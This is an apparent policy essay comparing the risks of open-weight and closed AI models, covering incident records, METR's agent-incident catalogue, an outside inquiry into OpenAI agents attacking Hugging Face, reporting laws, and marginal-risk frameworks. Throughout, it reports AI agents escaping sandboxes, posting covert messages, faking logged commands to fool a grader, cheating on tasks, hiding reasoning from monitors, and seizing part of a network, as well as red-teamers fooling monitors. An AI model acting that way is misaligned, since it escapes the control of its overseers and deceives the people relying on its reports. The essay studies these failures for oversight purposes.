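The wave of disclosures is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 did harm. A disclosure usually means that someone reported a flaw so that others could fix it. Defenders were searching with both kinds of model. In addition to the flaws found through Glasswing, Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, according to Axios. More disclosures may mean only that more people were looking. Epoch AI's Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) made this point about Glasswing in June. They found that a surge in spending made it unclear how much of the rise in reported vulnerabilities was due to Mythos's ability.

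Thefts are closer to what people fear, but they are hard to connect to a model. At the end of October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools, and that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert says the crypto industry was losing money to hackers long before any of these models existed, so it is a poor place to look for their effects.

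Investigators could not identify the model behind the July attack on Taiwan's government even from the attackers' own files. If attackers were running GLM-5.3 on their own computers, few of their victims would know. In early October, Lambert relied on the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to the model, but that lack would be roughly the same whether or not criminals were using it.

This objection does not apply to the most dramatic predictions. If hackers had crippled hospitals, banks and power grids in the weeks after 28 August, everyone would have noticed, even without knowing which model was responsible. That had not happened as of 30 October, which is evidence against the predictions of immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence about the milder forecast, which Lambert shares, that there would be more attacks than there would otherwise have been. OpenAI's president, Greg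 Brockman, had warned on 17 August that open models with this level of skill would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Checking that would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without GLM-5.3, during months when closed models were improving too.

Some kinds of evidence would help more than counting disclosures. Security companies could track how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after a fix is published, since GLM-5.3 made that work easier. A sharp fall in that time after August, especially among less skilled groups, would suggest that open models had made a difference, though attackers with access to closed models could also contribute. Stronger evidence would be files recovered from attackers showing that a group had used a private copy of GLM-5.3 for an attack it previously couldn't carry out. If neither turned up after a year or so of looking, Lambert's case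 would be considerably stronger than it was after five weeks.

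## What gets reported, and what incident counts can show

Incident counts from 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether open or closed models are safer. They include only incidents that someone noticed, traced to a model and made public, and each of those steps works differently for open and closed models. Closed models look worse in a simple tally because the entries for open models are fewer and vaguer.

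### Why the totals mislead

Incidents involving closed models are easier to detect because the developer can search its logs months later. When someone runs open weights privately, the developer has no logs to search, so accidents as well as attacks can go unnoticed. If a small company's agent, built on a downloaded model, accidentally gets into a stranger's server, the only transcript is on the company's machines, and perhaps nobody there will read it.

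Closed developers decide which of their findings to publish, which distorts the record in the other direction. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a Time article in which an OpenAI employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while". The office asks for a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and did something unauthorised, and asks how the company failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. The record for closed models may therefore have large gaps too, because companies did not disclose some incidents and did not look for others.

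People probably also use closed models far more than open ones, so closed models would have more incidents even if both kinds caused harm equally often per hour of use. Correcting for this would require knowing how much people use each kind, and nobody knows that for open models. Download counts help little, because one download may serve thousands of employees and another may never be used.

The best closed models are also more skilled than open ones, and a weaker model in OpenAI's sandbox would probably have failed to escape, leaving nothing to report. It would be fairer to compare open models with closed models of similar ability. Some of this year's accidents would then not count against closed models, but we would also have to expect similar accidents from open models before long.

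Finally, the most serious accidents of 2026 happened in tests with the filters against hacking switched off. They are better evidence of how carefully organisations run tests than of how often a closed model harms anyone in ordinary use. Testers have little choice but to switch the filters off. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, while GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks. Customers of a closed model never get to use it with the filters off, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it that way all the time.

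### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe one imaginary year.

| | Closed models | Open models run privately |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harmful incidents | 200 | 300 |
| Share that someone detects and traces to the model | 40% | 5% |
| Incidents detected | 80 | 15 |
| Share of those made public | 50% | 100% |
| Incidents on record | 40 | 15 |
| Hours of use | 100 million | 10 million |
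| Actual incidents per million hours | 2 | 30 |

Open models here cause one and a half times as many incidents as closed models, and 15 times as many per hour of use, but they have fewer than half as many on record.

Someone who sees only the record has to estimate the actual number of incidents by dividing the recorded number by the share that reach the record. In the example that share is 20% for closed models (40% are detected, and half of those are published) and 5% for open ones. In reality nobody knows either figure, and the estimate is very sensitive to both. If people traced 7.5% of the open-model incidents, the same 15 records would imply 200 actual incidents, the same as for closed models. At 15% they would imply only 100. Similarly, if closed developers published one in 20 of the incidents they detected, they would have four on record and would look much safer than the open models,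 with no change in the harm they caused.

An incident count is more useful when it comes with the number of cases searched. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs, and Anthropic found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts. These rates are specific to each organisation's test, and repeating the same search a year later would give some idea of whether things had improved. Anthropic's rate still depends on how reliably Claude, which did most of the reviewing, detected attacks.

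One well-documented incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can also disprove a general claim about closed developers, even if many others went unrecorded, but it can't show how often such incidents happen.

### METR's catalogue of 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more systematic record. It lists 44 cases in which an AI agent knowingly did something its user clearly did not want. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The catalogue leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of what people usually mean by misuse, because an agent that obeys a hacker is doing what its user wants.

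Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR found the other 24 in public documents, with the help of an AI agent. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post.

Anthropic has seven times as many public cases as OpenAI, and Google and Meta have none. The difference is more likely due to Anthropic publishing more about its models' misconduct than to its models behaving worse, since METR included only incidents that someone had described in enough detail. A company that publishes nothing would have no public cases. None of the 24 cases comes from a developer known mainly for open weights, so the catalogue can't be used to compare open and closed models.

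The 18 cases from METR's own tests are also a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting ones after a quick review.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an incident whose evidence an agent had erased would be unlikely to reach a public document. In July, OpenAI's agents did fake some of their logged commands, though only in small trials. METR warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

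METR assembled the catalogue for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the report's conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

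Some of the evidence about agents' motives came from cheating. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, highlights the finding that 16% of successes on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power.

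METR also tested the companies' defences. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because it would have had to write its plans where the monitors could read them. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, published on 22 October, in which employees of METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

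This work is more informative than a count of incidents because METR searched for problems and had some idea of how thorough its search was. But METR needed each company's consent, and none of the four is a Chinese open-weight developer. There is no comparable assessment of how agents behave inside Z.ai or Moonshot. Researchers can test those companies' published models without permission, but they cannot search the companies' logs.

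*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) suggests a way to rely less on companies. It searches openly available material for real cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals it should not have. In principle, this method can find cases involving open-weight or proprietary models, but only if somebody notices the behaviour and posts about it. A criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.3 has no reason to post about it.

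### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that companies would log incidents systematically and that independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would work out what the agents did and why, including whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

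METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, on much narrower terms. The table sets them beside what METR had proposed.

| | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Models | Run every model involved | Run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
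| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |

OpenAI originally offered two days. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts, which they believe covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week.

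OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used since May and their takeover of part of OpenAI's network on 19 July. The investigators could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not vouch for it.

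OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had included more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

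They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long to read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

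Politicians from both parties complained about how much OpenAI had held back. Senator Blumenthal's office accused the company of taking steps to "limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had withheld anything from METR and Redwood. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected to the redactions in its account. Democratic Representative Casar's office wrote in a letter that OpenAI's answers were insufficient because the company had not released the logs requested in an earlier letter.

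Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They say these concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

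The inquiry was valuable because it corrected OpenAI's first explanation of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, and OpenAI let the correction stand. It is less valuable as a precedent, because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could have refused altogether. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since the victim had already made the attack public. If agents damage only their developer's own systems, few outsiders will know there is anything to investigate.

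### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report some of what happens before a release. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law firm ZwillGen explains that all such developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, must report on their internal use of models. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires this every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule.

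Both duties cover unreleased models, and neither depends on whether the developer publishes its weights. An open-weight company that trains a large enough model has to report an accident in its own laboratory, just as OpenAI would. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and people who download the weights don't have the same duty to report merely because they use the model.

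The statute sets a high threshold for what counts as an incident. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, reports are due within 15 days, and catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An incident occurs when such a risk materialises, or when loss of control over a model or theft of its weights causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

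The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so only the provision on deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents did falsify records of their actions, but in the reasoning that the investigators read, they were trying to fool an automated grader rather than people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the provision covers that. The most serious known accident of its kind may therefore have fallen outside the main duty to report accidents.

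A large developer that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The public will learn little from the reports. Nobody can obtain them through a records request, and even state legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the emergency office will write an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Unless that report separates open models from closed ones and accidents from misuse, its total will have the same problems as existing totals.

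New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Open-weight developers of that size are not exempt, but smaller open-weight developers will not have to report incidents in New York, even those they would have to report in California. New York modelled its final text on California's, so a serious enough accident with an unreleased model should count as an incident in New York too.

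Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could show whether a company follows its own rules when it tests unreleased models, if auditors can see those tests. The requirement again depends on the developer's size, so it can apply to a large open-weight company, but the audits cannot cover copies of the weights on other people's computers.

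The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not from this duty. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice for such models. Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Signatories also agree to assess risks during development as well as after release. But the Act itself largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release its prototype, so the Act probably did not cover that model, though it may have covered Sol's smaller part in the attack.

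Secure AI Now notes that no US federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of the risks from internal use. A voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed models for hacking risk before release, but The Next Web reports that it has not so far covered open ones. The scheme may well be sensible, but it adds to the imbalance in the record because officials will find more problems in the models they examine.

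Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. An agency with the legal power to demand records could choose when to investigate and what to ask, without worrying about whether the company would invite it back. It could do this equally well at a company that publishes its weights. The police would still handle misuse of downloaded models.

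## How marginal-risk frameworks treat risk from the developer

Marginal-risk frameworks are meant to estimate how much harm publishing a model's weights would add. The decision to publish depends on that added harm, so it doesn't require a complete count of incidents. A framework can estimate the added harm well and still leave out accidents like those of July 2026, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI or Anthropic would publish the weights.

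### Six steps for judging an open release

The best-known framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought researchers disagreed about the dangers of open models partly because each study examined a different part of the problem. They therefore proposed taking one kind of misuse at a time and working through six steps:

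1. Name the threat, including who would do the harm, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk of this harm exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, beyond what those defences can handle.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using open models themselves.
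6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps in its risk framework and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases, one of which was sexual images made without consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and many image models could run on a phone or laptop. Existing defences were weak, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. Casper and colleagues have since reported that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child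 sexual abuse material, which supports that judgement.

The other case was software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. The researchers judged the marginal risk low, assuming defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

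The low rating dates from February 2024. Since then, GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks, and Hugging Face's defenders have found that leading closed models would not help them. The rating therefore needs to be reassessed. This is more a reason to repeat the analysis for each new generation of models than a fault in the framework.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. A footnote excludes AI takeover scenarios, and none of its steps covers how the developer trains, tests or uses its own model. Kapoor and colleagues do warn against assuming that a closed release is safer, and they want analysts to examine how well an API's safeguards work. This examination would show whether customers can bypass the safeguards, but not whether the developer's own agents can escape a sandbox.

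They also acknowledge that the framework is not a complete method for making release decisions. It does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How the US government and OpenAI used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took this approach when President Biden asked for a study of open models. After receiving 332 public comments, it published the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. The report advised the government to collect evidence, track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

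NTIA's *Background* chapter lists three conditions that a risk must meet to count as marginal:

- It is greater when the weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

The agency says the first condition excludes any risk "arising equally" from open and closed models. An accident during a developer's own tests is usually that kind of risk. Leaving it out made sense for NTIA, because restricting open weights would not prevent the accident. The agency did not conclude that closed models were safe. It wrote that the government should manage the risks of both, and its recommendations on audits and disclosure included closed models. But someone who read only the analysis of marginal risk would learn little about the risks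 it excludes.

NTIA also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public. The evidence for restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

OpenAI tried to gather evidence about risk before releasing gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how the company delayed the release and fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and published the weights. Such fine-tuning is a better test of misuse than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because attackers can remove the refusals.

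Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a "moving target", under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The next developer to make such a comparison could include those models in its baseline.

OpenAI's comparison did not cover how carefully the company had trained gpt-oss. This hardly mattered for the release decision, because any danger from the training had already passed.

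### What company policies cover

Large AI developers have written policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to use or release without more protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the company's models with the outside world in two ways.

One comparison is with the past. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with tools such as those available in 2021. The other is with competitors. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but only if:

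- this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- OpenAI announces the change,
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This condition does not distinguish between open and closed rivals, so a release by a careless closed developer could also meet it.

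The same document covers some internal use, including important agents that never leave the company. If a model is highly capable at hacking, OpenAI must guard against misbehavior by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. The document, dated April 2025, also warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

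These provisions did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A test run may not have counted as large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs because it considered them the riskiest. The framework is also concerned with very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the attack did far less harm than that.

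*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to models misbehaving inside the company but called the planned safeguards inadequate. It also criticized OpenAI for not saying how certain it must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI has since begun to fill the gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, as well as autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Copying another company's credentials and private code arguably qualifies. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

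These protections cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a developer under pressure has a reason to monitor less.

Other companies' policies have contained similar ideas. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Meta's February 2025 policy based its threshold partly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which requires comparing the model with existing tools. Google said in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It revised the policy that September to extend some safety reviews to large-scale internal use. Companies revise these policies often, so later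 versions may differ.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies also tend to include testing during training and conditions for halting development. As written, these policies cover much more than a model's release, but outsiders have trouble checking whether companies follow them. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

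### Why the developer's conduct cancels out

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must either publish the weights or sell access through an API. The expected harm over the following year has three parts:

- **D** is harm from the developer's own conduct, such as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.
- **M** is deliberate misuse by outsiders, such as the espionage through Claude Code.
- **T** is harm from theft or leakage, such as the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

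Expected harm takes account of both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Some incidents need dividing between categories. Grok's sexual images, for example, combined misuse by users with product decisions by xAI. If each piece of harm is counted only once, then:

Total risk = D + M + T

The marginal risk of publishing is the total for the open release minus the total for the closed one:

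Marginal risk = (D open − D closed) + (M open − M closed) + (T open − T closed)

If the developer would train, test and use its models in the same way either way, D is the same in both totals and the first bracket is zero. Once the weights are public, there is also almost nothing left to steal, so T is close to zero for the open release. (Any harm that people do with the public copies belongs in M.) This leaves:

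Marginal risk = (M open − M closed) − T closed

Publishing the weights adds misuse but removes the risk of theft. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of expected harm.

| Source of harm | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| D, the developer's conduct | 60 | 60 |
| M, misuse by outsiders | 15 | 40 |
| T, theft or leakage | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

Publishing the weights adds 20 units of harm, so keeping them closed is the safer choice. But 60 of the 80 units that remain with closed weights come from the developer's conduct (D). Reducing D by a third would prevent as much harm as keeping the weights closed, and the developer could do both.

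The marginal comparison doesn't show this, because the answer would be 20 whether D were 6 or 600. With D at 6, publishing would raise the total from 26 to 46, or about 77%. With D at 600, it would raise the total from 620 to 640, or about 3%. The release decision would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a government that worked only on release decisions would neglect nearly all of the danger.

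Theft can also count against closed weights only up to a limit. If a thief put the weights online, the extra misuse would be about the same as if the developer had published them, which is 25 units in this example. A value of 5 for T therefore corresponds to a one-in-five chance of theft. Even certain theft would raise T only to 25, making the two totals equal. Theft would make the closed release worse only if a stolen copy did more harm than a published one, which is possible if the thief keeps the copy secret from defenders.

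These three categories leave out accidents by outsiders who mean no harm. The UK AI Security Institute had one with Mythos 5, and a company that downloads an open model could have one too. Such accidents probably add more risk when weights are open. If they added 5 units to the closed total and 15 to the open one, the marginal risk would rise from 20 to 30.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table returns to the three categories and changes the invented numbers one assumption at a time.

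| Assumption | Closed: D + M + T | Open: D + M + T | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60 + 15 + 5 = 80 | 60 + 40 + 0 = 100 | 20 |
| Only the closed developer uses stronger models internally | 90 + 15 + 5 = 110 | 60 + 40 + 0 = 100 | −10 |
| Open and closed developers both do so | 90 + 15 + 5 = 110 | 90 + 40 + 0 = 130 | 20 |
| Defenders benefit from the open release | 60 + 15 + 5 = 80 | 60 + 25 + 0 = 85 | 5 |
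| A similar open model already exists | 60 + 35 + 1 = 96 | 60 + 40 + 0 = 100 | 4 |

If the closed developer keeps stronger models for internal use and the open developer does not, the risk from the developer no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the open release becomes the safer one. Some evidence suggests that closed developers do this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model and that it routinely trains exploratory versions like it.

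But this counts against closed weights only if keeping the weights closed causes the extra internal use. A company that publishes one model can also hold back a stronger one, in which case D rises for both and cancels again. Little is known about which models Z.ai and Moonshot use internally, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

If defenders benefit from the open release, M falls. In this example, they would have to prevent 20 of the 40 units of misuse for the open release to match the closed one. Hugging Face benefited in this way from using GLM-5.2, but such help counts towards a new model's marginal benefit only if defenders could not have got similar help elsewhere. Hugging Face already had GLM-5.2, so a later release would help it only if the new model were better.

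The pre-release testing that Dario Amodei proposed in Anthropic's July statement would only partly settle whether defenders gain more than attackers, because testing the model alone cannot measure how quickly hospitals or software companies would start using it.

In the last row, attackers can already download a similar model and would cause 20 of the 25 extra units of misuse with it anyway. Theft also matters less, because a thief gains less. Publishing therefore adds only 4 units instead of 20, although the new model is no safer. The release looks better because it is compared with a more dangerous world, in which the closed total has risen from 80 to 96.

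### Does the baseline let risk creep upwards?

Critics of marginal risk worry that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a rule allows any release that adds less than 5 units of risk, ten releases that each add 4 units would all pass, although together they would add 40. The least cautious developer can also raise the baseline for everybody else because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

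The usual reply is that the baseline describes the world as it is. If attackers already have a model, refusing to publish an equivalent one does not take it away from them but does deprive everyone else of the benefits. Anthropic made essentially this argument in June, when it said weaker models could do what the Fable 5 jailbreak made possible.

Competition between companies makes the reply more persuasive in any individual case. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks, while saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. A company that knows a rival will step in can reasonably doubt that its refusal prevents much harm. But every company can reason this way, and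 if they all do, none of them will refuse.

NTIA anticipated the objection, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one, and that the risks from all of them need managing. OpenAI's clause is meant to keep developers from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to one another. It requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain better than those of the rival that triggered the change, but weak safeguards could meet that requirement if the rival has almost none.

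The objection is right that marginal risk should not be the only test, but it does not show that the comparison gives the wrong answer about a single release. The two problems need different remedies, and the obvious remedy for the gradual increase is a fixed baseline, as in OpenAI's comparison with 2021. By that standard, a model that gives a novice substantial new help with a biological weapon remains dangerous however many rivals release similar models, although OpenAI can adjust the safeguards it requires.

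Another remedy is to limit total risk. NTIA's proposal that the government develop indicators and thresholds for action is a step toward this. A limit on the total would also count the risk from the developer's own conduct. If the limit in the starting example were 90 units, the developer could not publish a model with a total of 100, but it could if it first cut D from 60 to 45, bringing the total to 85. Nobody can yet measure these quantities well enough to apply such a rule precisely, but even a rough version would give open and closed developers a reason to make their testing safer.

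### Models that companies do not release

A marginal-risk comparison begins when someone considers releasing a model. Some of the most capable models may never get that far.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell. The article, published by Axios in November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

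Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The sources are anonymous and the article gives few details of the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were. But the central claim is plausible, because the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

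Keeping a model internal prevents nearly all misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't change the developer's conduct and may make the model more attractive to thieves. In the invented numbers for a closed developer with stronger internal models, risk from the developer (D) is 90, misuse (M) is zero and theft (T) is 5. The total is 95, compared with 80 for the ordinary closed release in the starting example. Withholding the model does not make it safe, but it still helps, because selling the model would add misuse to the 95.

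An Anthropic spokesperson agreed, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had also recently accepted a delay in training a model to allow more time for security, the spokesperson said. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

One idea under discussion is for companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell products built with the models' help. This would preserve much of the commercial value and avoid giving criminals direct access, but outsiders would be least able to observe the most capable models. Employees at several companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would choose profit over safety.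 Keeping the models internal would not remove the profit incentive, because a company can profit from a model that speeds up its own research.

### Testing before internal use as well as before release

Proposals for mandatory testing differ mainly in when the tests would happen. The July proposal by Anthropic's Amodei would apply equally to open and closed models but exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Amodei says the system would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons. But the tests would come before release, so a model that a company kept for itself could go untested.

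Petropoulos and colleagues propose tiered release, with stricter conditions for the weights of more advanced models. For some models, only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights. Tiering could reduce misuse without treating every open model alike, but it also addresses the risks of releasing weights rather than risk from the developer.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes checks at a much earlier stage. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind much of the agents' persistence. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that AI developers cannot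 yet match the rigour of those industries.

Of these proposals, OpenAI's does the most to address the developer's conduct, and it would also suit companies that publish their weights. Its weakness is that a company might assess its own documents. OpenAI had relevant rules in 2025 and several warnings in 2026, but its staff still allowed the ExploitGym tests to continue. An outside reviewer who could delay a run would make the documentation more than a formality.

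Testing a model before internal use is also difficult in practice, because a test is a kind of internal use. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of how dangerous they were. A developer therefore has to secure the sandbox and start monitoring before it knows what the model can do. OpenAI now follows roughly this order with its most capable models. On 7 August it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It required its strictest security for work involving the model, required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard.

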